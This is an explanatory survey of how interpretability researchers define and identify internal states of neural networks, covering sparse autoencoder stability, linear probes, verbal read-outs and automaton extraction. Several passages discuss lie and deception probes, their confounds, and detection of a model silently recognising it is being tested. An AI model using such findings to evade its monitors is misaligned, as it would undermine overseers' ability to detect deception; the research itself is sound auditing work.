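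The stability of features between training runs depends strongly on k, the number of features active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. They found that 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128, and 3% with k = 256, where most features had almost stopped firing. In the physics networks, Patil and colleagues found average similarities of 0.33 to 0.37 between runs, with 1 or 2% of features above 0.7.

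Studies disagree about which type of SAE is the most consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues got the best results from TopK SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with a sparsity penalty more stable. Braun and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs with this penalty learned similar features from different seeds, unless they were trained only to preserve the model's output. Evidently many different dictionaries can preserve the same output, so an auditor could not decide which features to use from a test of output alone.

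### What changes between seeds

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have described the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated how likely each of its features was to reappear:

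p̂_i = X_i / 95,

where X_i is the number of other SAEs containing a feature whose similarity to feature i is at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if p̂_i was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half the features were stable, and 8 to 10% were unstable. (The paper's tables give slightly different shares for this setup.) Training on up to 10 billion tokens did not get rid of the unstable ones.

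Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result through the rest of GPT-2. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. The two groups also responded to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

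The unstable features occupied a similar subspace in each SAE, even though the individual features did not recur. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of some directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs still found similar planes.

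This shows how a network could have a reproducible structure without reproducible features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. The subspace is also far too large for an auditor to treat as one property. Its effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions really uses, was about 450 to 500 of the 768 available (59 to 65%), compared with about 80% for the stable features.

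### Circles and other curved shapes

A subspace is easier to justify when the property itself has more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues (2024) that a group of SAE features in GPT-2 traces a cycle for the names of the weekdays. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, they would be about 51 degrees apart. A direction pointing at Monday would then give Tuesday and Sunday the same value, 0.62 of Monday's, so an auditor using only that direction could not tell them apart. No single direction would preserve the order of the days around the circle, but two coordinates would be enough to recover both the day and its neighbours.

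Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE can capture a curved shape, or manifold. A small group of features may span the whole space that contains it, or many features may each cover a small part. On the imaginary circle, one SAE might have a feature for each day, giving seven active sets. Another might have four features, pointing up, down, left and right. If Monday lies exactly to the right, this SAE has five active sets, because Wednesday and Thursday share one and Friday and Saturday share another. Turning the four directions by 20 degrees leaves four sets, with Monday and Sunday sharing one. All three SAEs can rebuild the circle perfectly.

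The test for shared features would not distinguish the two four-feature dictionaries. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and in this plane each feature of one dictionary is within 45 degrees of some feature of the other. Stable features in real models could therefore be just neighbouring directions in a shared subspace. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features fire. At k = 64, the activity of a stable feature and its best match in another SAE had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. This is good evidence that most of the matches in that model were real, though the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

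### Choosing between a feature and a subspace

The evidence supports using a single feature when it reappears across seeds and fires on the same tokens each time. An auditor with only one SAE can estimate stability using the method of Lim and colleagues, who predicted it from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity of a feature to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Unexpectedly, crowded features were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. A convincing description of a feature is much weaker evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and still obtained features whose descriptions scored well, but far fewer of them were stable.

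A subspace is safer to track than individual features when different runs find the same subspace but divide it into different features, or when the property lies on a curve. Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The auditor can compare two occurrences, with activations h₁ and h₂, by the distance ‖Vᵀh₁ − Vᵀh₂‖. This distance stays the same if another SAE picks different directions within the same subspace, so it doesn't depend on the seed. On the weekday circle, the distance would be the same for all three dictionaries.

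However, an auditor who uses a subspace still has to decide which activations in it belong together. A feature is either active or inactive, but almost every activation has some component in any given subspace, so the auditor has to set a distance or draw boundaries again, with all the problems of clustering. For the tracker, the safest subspace is the entire plane, which returns the two original numbers without settling which of them matters. The auditor also loses the short description that makes a feature useful in a report. Others can check the claim "the feature for legal citations became active" against the text, but a movement within a space of several hundred dimensions has no obvious meaning.

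Rare features make this choice especially hard because they are the least consistent across seeds. The removal tests suggest that unstable features have little effect on average, but those tests used ordinary text. An auditor who merges or ignores unstable features could miss a tendency that appears in one conversation in a million, because a feature that signals it could be both unstable and important when it fires. Song, Muhamed and colleagues list the consistency of rare but potentially critical features as an open problem. Until researchers solve it, failing to find such a feature in one SAE is little reason to conclude that the model lacks the corresponding state.

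## States defined by what a probe can read

An auditor who knows in advance which property matters can train a probe for it instead of relying on a sparse autoencoder to find it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. Training one requires example inputs, labels showing which inputs have the property, and the network's activations on each input. Two occurrences then belong to the same state type if the probe gives them the same label.

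Most probes use logistic regression. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained one to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an outside tool, such as a source of market data, at its next step. For an activation h, such a probe computes

p = σ(wᵀh + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the estimated probability that the agent needs a tool, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Tatsat and Shater apply the formula to SAE feature strengths instead of raw activations, which makes it easier to see what raised the score.) The auditor then picks a threshold τ and applies the label when p is at least τ, which happens when

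wᵀh + b ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

The points where the two sides are equal form a flat boundary that divides activation space into two half-spaces. Raising τ shifts the boundary without rotating it. Every activation falls on exactly one side, so a probe produces a partition, which a distance threshold does not. However, the auditor fixes the number of state types before recording anything. One yes-or-no probe gives two types, and m such probes give up to 2^m. Another probe by Tatsat and Shater sorts tool calls into low, medium and high risk, so it gives three.

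On the parity tracker, a probe with w = (1, 0), b = 0 and τ = 0.5 separates even strings from odd ones. A length probe with w = (0, 1), b = −0.15 and the same τ separates strings of two or more letters from shorter ones. On the string aba, the parity probe labels the four occurrences even, odd, odd and even, so under that probe the run ends in the state where it started. The length probe labels them short, short, long and long, so under that probe the run ends in a different state. An auditor who combines the two probes finds a different state at each of the four occurrences.

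The threshold matters most when the state is rare. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates a probe on the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The probe's threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary completions. Suppose such a probe caught every lie, and one answer in 1,000 was a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag all 100 lies and about 1,000 honest answers, so only one flag in eleven would be correct. The wording of the follow-up question made less difference. Asking instead whether the answer was truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) from 0.82 to 0.79.

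### The argument from decoding

It is tempting to go from "a probe can decode this property" to "the network is in that state". Even if we set aside probes whose readings flip during a conversation and frozen probes that outlive an update to the model, the argument needs four premises:

1. A probe predicts the property accurately from the activations on new inputs.
2. It can do so because the activations carry information about that property, and not just about something that accompanied it in training.
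3. The network uses this information.
4. A network that carries and uses information about a property is in the state that the auditor has named after it.

Auditors can measure accuracy directly, but the other premises need separate evidence.

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from anything the network has computed. If each activation has d numbers, a linear probe can fit any labels on d + 1 activations, as long as the activations are affinely independent. For example, if d is 4,096, an auditor could label 4,097 prompts by flipping a coin and still train a probe that scores 100% on them. Testing on new prompts usually exposes this, but may not if those prompts reuse words whose labels the probe has memorised.

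Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to separate the capacity of the probe from the content of the representation, as Cárdenas Piepereit explains in *Before the Word* (2026). In a control task, the experimenter assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe used on the real task to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

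Suppose we give random labels to the seven activations in the tracker's table. A probe that stores each activation with its label gets both parity and the random labels right, so its selectivity is zero. A linear probe has to separate the labels with a straight line, which is possible for only 36 of the 128 ways of labelling the seven activations. Its success with parity is therefore better evidence that the tracker's activations themselves separate even from odd. But selectivity doesn't measure whether the real labels described the right property.

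### Labels that follow something else

Probes can fail in the same way as the experimenter with the red apples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes of truth, lying and deception for this failure. Three open models answered factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in one of 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, which produced 8,916 answers.

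In these data, the system prompt (the standing instructions that set the role) predicts perfectly whether an answer is true, so a probe could do well just by detecting the role. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true and false answers under the same role prompt. Many of the probes then failed to distinguish the two answers.

Three further datasets helped to explain why. In each, truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt requests the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the comparison is between "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but in the right one. Another includes examples that reward wrong answers, so that a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. In the last, the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least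 one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three, though it may still follow some untested confound. The datasets are artificial, so they show which property a probe follows but not how often it would be wrong in ordinary use.

The role-playing answers also make it unclear whose belief a truth probe should track. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently states as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this standard, but it may detect a different state well. An auditor who reports that "the model believed its answer" has to specify whether that means the assistant's belief or the character's.

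### Information that the network does not use

An auditor who relied on the length probe would report a change of state, from short to long, that does not affect the tracker's answers.

Trained networks contain similar cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count. An auditor using only a probe would have located the count in the final layer and missed the middle-layer activations that affected the prediction.

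In language models, the features a probe reads can partly overlap with those that affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features. It ranked the features by how closely their directions line up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common. When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, removing features that ranked high on both lists from its activations changed between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

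Ranking the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap to 12.2% against 8.5%. The experiment shows that features with little influence on the model's answer can change a probe's score a good deal. This does not mean that the model ignores truth, since the probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour.

An auditor can also conclude too quickly that a network ignores something. Suppose the tracker had a third number that duplicated its first, and it computed its answers from the duplicate. Deleting the first number would change no answers, but parity would still be present and in use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a fresh probe on the altered activations before interpreting such a result. When the deletion did remove the information from every linear probe, the models in that study relied on what the probes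 had read. However, in each of the pretrained models, the layer where a probe read best was different from the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a failed deletion. In one layer, the targeted information could still be decoded afterwards, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, so the model's unchanged behaviour was no evidence that it didn't use that information.

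### Content and attitude

Even when the network uses the information, the auditor may mislabel the state. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes towards it. One system may expect that a war will break out, and another may have the outbreak of war as its goal. These states have the same content but would lead to very different behaviour. A state type is then a pair of an attitude and a content, and two occurrences match only if they share both. Chalmers uses "attitude" in a broad sense in which even a thermostat can have a goal, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether networks have minds.

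A probe trained to separate text about war from other text would detect that content. To separate expecting a war from aiming at one, the auditor needs correctly labeled examples with the same content and different attitudes. Chalmers points out that correct labels are available in artificial settings such as the board game Othello, where the experimenter knows which squares hold black pieces. To label goals, an auditor would need independent information about what the model is aiming at, which is usually what the auditor is trying to find out.

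Deception probes show how hard this is in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a common design. The experimenter instructs a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplies the same factual statement as its response in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The experimenter leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

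The experimenter supplies the words in this training data, so the model does not choose to deceive anyone. One prompt asks the model to play a deceptive person, and the other does not. The probe could therefore learn to detect an intention to deceive, a role, or simply the topic of deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite Parrack and colleagues (2025), who found that such probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

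Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent. But the performance of probes that detect the topic of deception would also depend on the instructions and not on the facts, so this result doesn't show whether the probes detect intent or topic.

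Natarajan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random deceptive response gets a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over ten test sets. On one of them, which puts models under pressure to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly, its AUC was 0.374, so it gave the honest response the higher score more often than not. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 there, although they selected it after seeing the test results.

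An auditor could check for confusion between deceiving and describing deception by collecting four kinds of transcript.

| Topic | The model answers honestly | The model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Shop opening hours | It gives the correct hours | It gives false hours on purpose |
| A fraud trial | It summarises the fraud accurately | It misreports the trial on purpose |

A probe for deception should separate the columns, honest answers from deceptive ones, while a probe for topic would separate the rows, shops from fraud. Both probes would give the same results on a test set that contained only honest answers about shops and deceptive answers about fraud.

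The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four stricter conditions for calling a probed state a belief. The representation should generally be right where the model is in a position to know (accuracy). It should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true (coherence). It should work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and the model's outputs should depend on it (use). The tracker's representation of length meets the first three conditions but fails on use. Some probes fail an earlier condition. Natarajan and colleagues mention a truth probe that misclassified the negations of statements from its own training set. All four conditions concern belief, so meeting them would not identify a representation as a goal or an intention to deceive.

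### Read-outs in words

Probes can find only the states that somebody has thought to label, as Pierucci and colleagues emphasise. Some newer methods turn activations into words, so the auditor doesn't need a separate set of labels for each property.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a method from two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and computes an activation AR(z) from it. Training makes the squared error

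‖h − AR(z)‖²

small on average, which rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor to rebuild h. Both copies first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

It makes more sense to count two occurrences as the same state when their descriptions make the same claim than when the descriptions match word for word. The verbalizer draws its words at random, so one activation can receive two different descriptions. Exact wording also matters little to the reconstructor, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly. But to compare claims, a person or another model has to decide which descriptions make the claim, so the method becomes a classifier again.

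Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it this way to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found such a sign in any of the 50 descriptions. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 1,000 descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. The rule flagged 2 of 50 ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and representing that topic is different from believing that the conversation is itself an evaluation. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are the same kind of false alarm as a deception probe firing on fiction.

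A description can also be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many descriptions contain false claims about the text, such as quotations that do not appear in it. Claims about the general theme or that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection, that a description can identify an activation without revealing what it contains.

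*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), however, presents evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. In one task, the model Qwen3-8B had to infer the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself. Descriptions can therefore suggest states that the auditor would not have found by questioning the model, but each suggestion needs an independent check.

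### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words that an activation disposes a model to produce. For each layer ℓ, their Jacobian lens (J-lens) averages a derivative over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions t and t′ in which t′ is the same as t or later:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at position t alters the final-layer activation at position t′. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of at most k of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

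An auditor could count two occurrences as the same state when the same words are active in the J-space. This would ignore most of the activation, since the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. But that part has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the J-space part of the item's representation with that of another item, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the representation did so in only 5%.

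For the tracker, we can treat the first number as the score for "even". A small increase in it raises the current score by the same amount. It also raises the score at a later position if the letters in between include an even number of a's, and lowers it if they include an odd number. When both letters are equally likely, these later effects cancel out and the average keeps only the immediate effect. Length doesn't affect any score, so the lens leaves it out and gives two states, even and odd. But if the average covered only later positions, parity would disappear too, even though every later answer depends on it.

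The J-space can also omit a property that a real model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. It supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the read-out until they asked the model to name the part of speech.

Other verbal read-outs can also miss information. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of objects and looked for the objects' names in their activations. Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt to see which words the model produces, did little better than chance. A similarity measure and a test that transplanted activations both found information about the names, but the evidence was weaker when the transplant covered only one position.

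Even when a word appears in the J-space, the model's attitude toward the concept remains unclear. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. A list of active words also lacks sentence structure. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". An auditor who sees "trick" in a read-out still has to find out whether the model is planning a trick or has noticed one in the text.

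## States defined by what the network does next

An auditor could try to distinguish a model that is planning a trick from one that has merely noticed a trick by what each goes on to do, since the two will eventually behave differently. This criterion says that two histories put a network in the same state if it would respond in the same way to anything that could follow. The auditor needs no distance measure, dictionary of features or labelled examples. The rotated network from the first section has the same states as the original because the two behave alike, and the same is true of any other network that behaves like the original but computes its answers differently.

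### Myhill-Nerode equivalence

For a network that accepts or rejects strings, the criterion has had an exact form since the 1950s. Let L be the set of strings that the network accepts. Two strings s₁ and s₂ are Myhill-Nerode equivalent if, for every continuation x, including the empty one,

s₁x ∈ L if and only if s₂x ∈ L,

where s₁x is the string s₁ followed by x. This relation partitions all strings into classes. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues use in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), L is a regular language exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest automaton for L then has one state per class. Any two states of that automaton therefore have at least one continuation that separates them.

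For the parity tracker, let "even" count as acceptance. The empty continuation separates every even string from every odd one. No continuation separates two strings of the same parity, because adding the same letters to both leaves both even or both odd. The tracker therefore has two states, and on the string aba it ends in the state where it started.

Comparing only the present output would merge states that lead to different outputs later. For example, suppose a counter outputs "yes" when the number of a's so far is a multiple of three and "no" otherwise. It outputs "no" after both a and aa, but if each is followed by one more a, it outputs "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. The counter therefore has three states, even though it has only two outputs.

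### Causal states

A language model assigns probabilities to continuations instead of accepting or rejecting them. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, has a version of the criterion for this case. Two pasts s₁ and s₂ belong to the same causal state if

P(w | s₁) = P(w | s₂) for every continuation w.

For a language model, P(w | s) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens of w.

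For example, suppose a source of 0s and 1s always emits 1 after a 0, and emits 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 1. A past that ends in 0 and a past that ends in 1 are in different causal states because they give different probabilities for the next symbol. Two pasts that end in the same symbol give the same probabilities for the whole future, because the rule depends only on the last symbol, so the source has two causal states.

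Two pasts can be followed by the same strings but with different probabilities, which puts them in different causal states. Suppose the source emitted 0 with probability 1/2 after a single 1 but 1/4 after a longer run of 1s. The permitted strings would be the same as before, but there would be three causal states.

Matching next-token probabilities isn't enough either. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that cycles endlessly through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen only the bits 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who has seen only 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should think the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But for the next two bits, the first observer should expect 00 or 10, and the second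 01, 10 or 11.

In a conversation, the user writes some of the future tokens, and an auditor is usually not interested in how well the model would predict those. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this kind as transducers, which have a probability for each sequence of outputs given a sequence of inputs. For a chat model, two histories then match if the model would give the same distribution of replies to every possible series of user messages.

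### Extraction by queries

No auditor can try every continuation, but the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, can find the states of an automaton from a limited number of tests. It uses two kinds of test. In a membership query, the auditor runs the network on a string and records whether the network accepts it. In an equivalence query, the auditor proposes an automaton and looks for a counterexample, a string that either the automaton or the network accepts but the other rejects.

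The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each string and a column for each continuation, and it provisionally treats strings with identical rows as one state. For the counter that detects multiples of three, the table starts with one column, for the empty continuation, which divides the strings into a "yes" group and a "no" group. The algorithm then proposes a two-state automaton in which further a's never lead from "no" back to "yes". The string aaa is a counterexample, so the algorithm takes a continuation from it, a single a, and adds a column for that continuation.

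| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |

The rows for a and aa now differ, so the algorithm splits the "no" state. The string aaa has the same row as the empty string, so it doesn't add a fourth state. The next equivalence query finds no counterexample, and the algorithm stops with three states.

Equivalence queries are the hard part, since a network can't be compared with an automaton on infinitely many strings. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the network's activations to guide the search for a counterexample. The method partitions the hidden vectors, starting with a single part, and derives a second automaton from the partition, as Omlin and Giles did from their grid. It then explores the two automata side by side.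 When they disagree about a string, the network's output for that string shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, a trained classifier splits one of its parts and the exploration starts again.

The method uses the partition only to help its search, and takes the final states from the network's behaviour. The final automaton has separate states only for strings that the network treats differently, so the method cannot inflate the count as a fine grid can. Weiss and colleagues tested it on networks trained on random languages whose smallest automata had 10 states. Nearly all the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states (one had 155), and they agreed with their networks on over 99% of test strings, even at a length of 1,000 letters. On the same networks, a grid that split each coordinate into only two parts often gave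 more than 60,000 states.

The search also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The extraction quickly found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

But Weiss and colleagues warn that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the method to small transformers, using the activations just before the final scores. They trained some of them to track the parity of the 1s in 32-symbol strings. In two runs out of three, the extraction returned exactly the correct two-state automaton. Yet the transformers went wrong after about 17 symbols on average,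 and near the end of 100-symbol strings they were right only 46% of the time. An auditor who saw only the automaton would have concluded that the transformers had the two states of a parity tracker, even though they did not behave like one on longer strings.

In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on a language whose strings contain only 1s. The correct automaton for this language has a second state for strings that contain a 0, which no continuation can make acceptable. The training data included only strings in the language, so no training example reached that state. The extracted automata matched the transformers' test predictions perfectly and correctly omitted the second state.

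### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used Myhill-Nerode equivalence to test whether a model has the same states as the system that produced its training data. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string, so they count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. Histories with the same set of accepted continuations form a class. Grouping histories whose continuation probabilities differ only slightly would not give a partition.

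Their measures look at the boundary between two states, which is the set of continuations that one state accepts and the other rejects only at the last token. Write B_W for the true boundary and B_m for the model's. Write D_W and D_m for all the continuations, of whatever length, that the true automaton and the model accept after the first history but not after the second. Then

precision = |B_m ∩ D_W| / |B_m| and recall = |B_W ∩ D_m| / |B_W|.

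Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same true state. There is nothing to distinguish, so precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 if it isn't. A model that splits one true state into several does badly on this test. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, and a model that merges several true states into one has low recall on it.

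For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence consists of the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. The true state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives almost 21 million states. They trained transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths with random changes to imitate traffic ("noisy" paths), and on random walks. They compared their own scores with two existing measures, which were the share of predicted next turns that are legal and the accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection.

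| Training data | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models score almost perfectly on the existing tests of whether they have learned the map. The model trained on random walks also tells different states apart. But for half of the states, it accepts different continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner with the same destination. An auditor would count one state after both routes using the probe, but two using the model's behaviour. Looking only one turn ahead would have hidden this disagreement, because the same model scores 100% for compression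 on single-turn continuations.

However, the compression test is very strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model accepts after one route, and failed the pair if any turn in any of them fell below the threshold after the other route. If the 30 continuations contained 1,000 turns in total and failures were independent, a failure rate of one turn in about 1,400 would fail half of the pairs. A model can therefore score 0.50 even if its behaviour after the two routes is nearly always the same.

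Still, the differences had consequences. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result. They also forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

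They found similar gaps elsewhere. GPT-4 solved all their logic puzzles about seating three people, but its compression score was only 0.21 on pairs of different clue sets that left the same seatings open. Two models of the board game Othello did equally well on the existing tests, but the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

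That zero may be partly unfair. The moves of a championship game carry information about the players as well as the board, so two openings that reach the same position can justify different predictions. The openings then lead to different causal states of the training data, even though the position is the same under the rules of Othello. The same applies to language models, because predicting text well includes working out which kind of user is writing it, as Shai and colleagues note. But information about the players can't explain why the championship model finished only 5% of its games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced with random legal ones.

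### Adversarial sequences

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold is arbitrary, since a token with a probability of 0.011 counts as accepted and one with 0.009 does not. Their own test requires only that the move the model chooses be legal. They trained 24 chess models and had an adversary play White against each. The adversary always picked the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

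Each of the 24 models made at least one illegal move, even though those trained on the largest datasets had chosen legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time in ordinary testing. The adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games failed less than 40% of the time when games began with openings from its training data, but 86% of the time after 60 random legal moves.

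Many of the models also became unreliable once a game was longer than the 150 moves allowed in training. Such a model can treat the same board differently depending on how many moves came before, so it has several states for what the rules of chess count as one. The parity tracker's record of length adds no such states, because it never affects an answer.

Linear probes did not reveal these failures. In one attack, the adversary tried to make a probe misread the board. In the models trained on large datasets, 81 to 98% of the illegal moves this attack produced were also illegal on the board that the probe had read. The correct board could still be decoded from the activations when the model broke the rules.

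### Belief states

In chess and on the street map, the history fixes the true state. Often it doesn't, and the best an observer can do is to give each possible state a probability. A hidden Markov model is a source with a list of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a hidden state, possibly the same one. For each token x, a matrix T^(x) holds the probability, for every pair of states i and j, of emitting x and moving from i to j. A belief state η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and an ideal observer updates it after each token by the rule

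η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of x. The word "belief" here means only this list of numbers.

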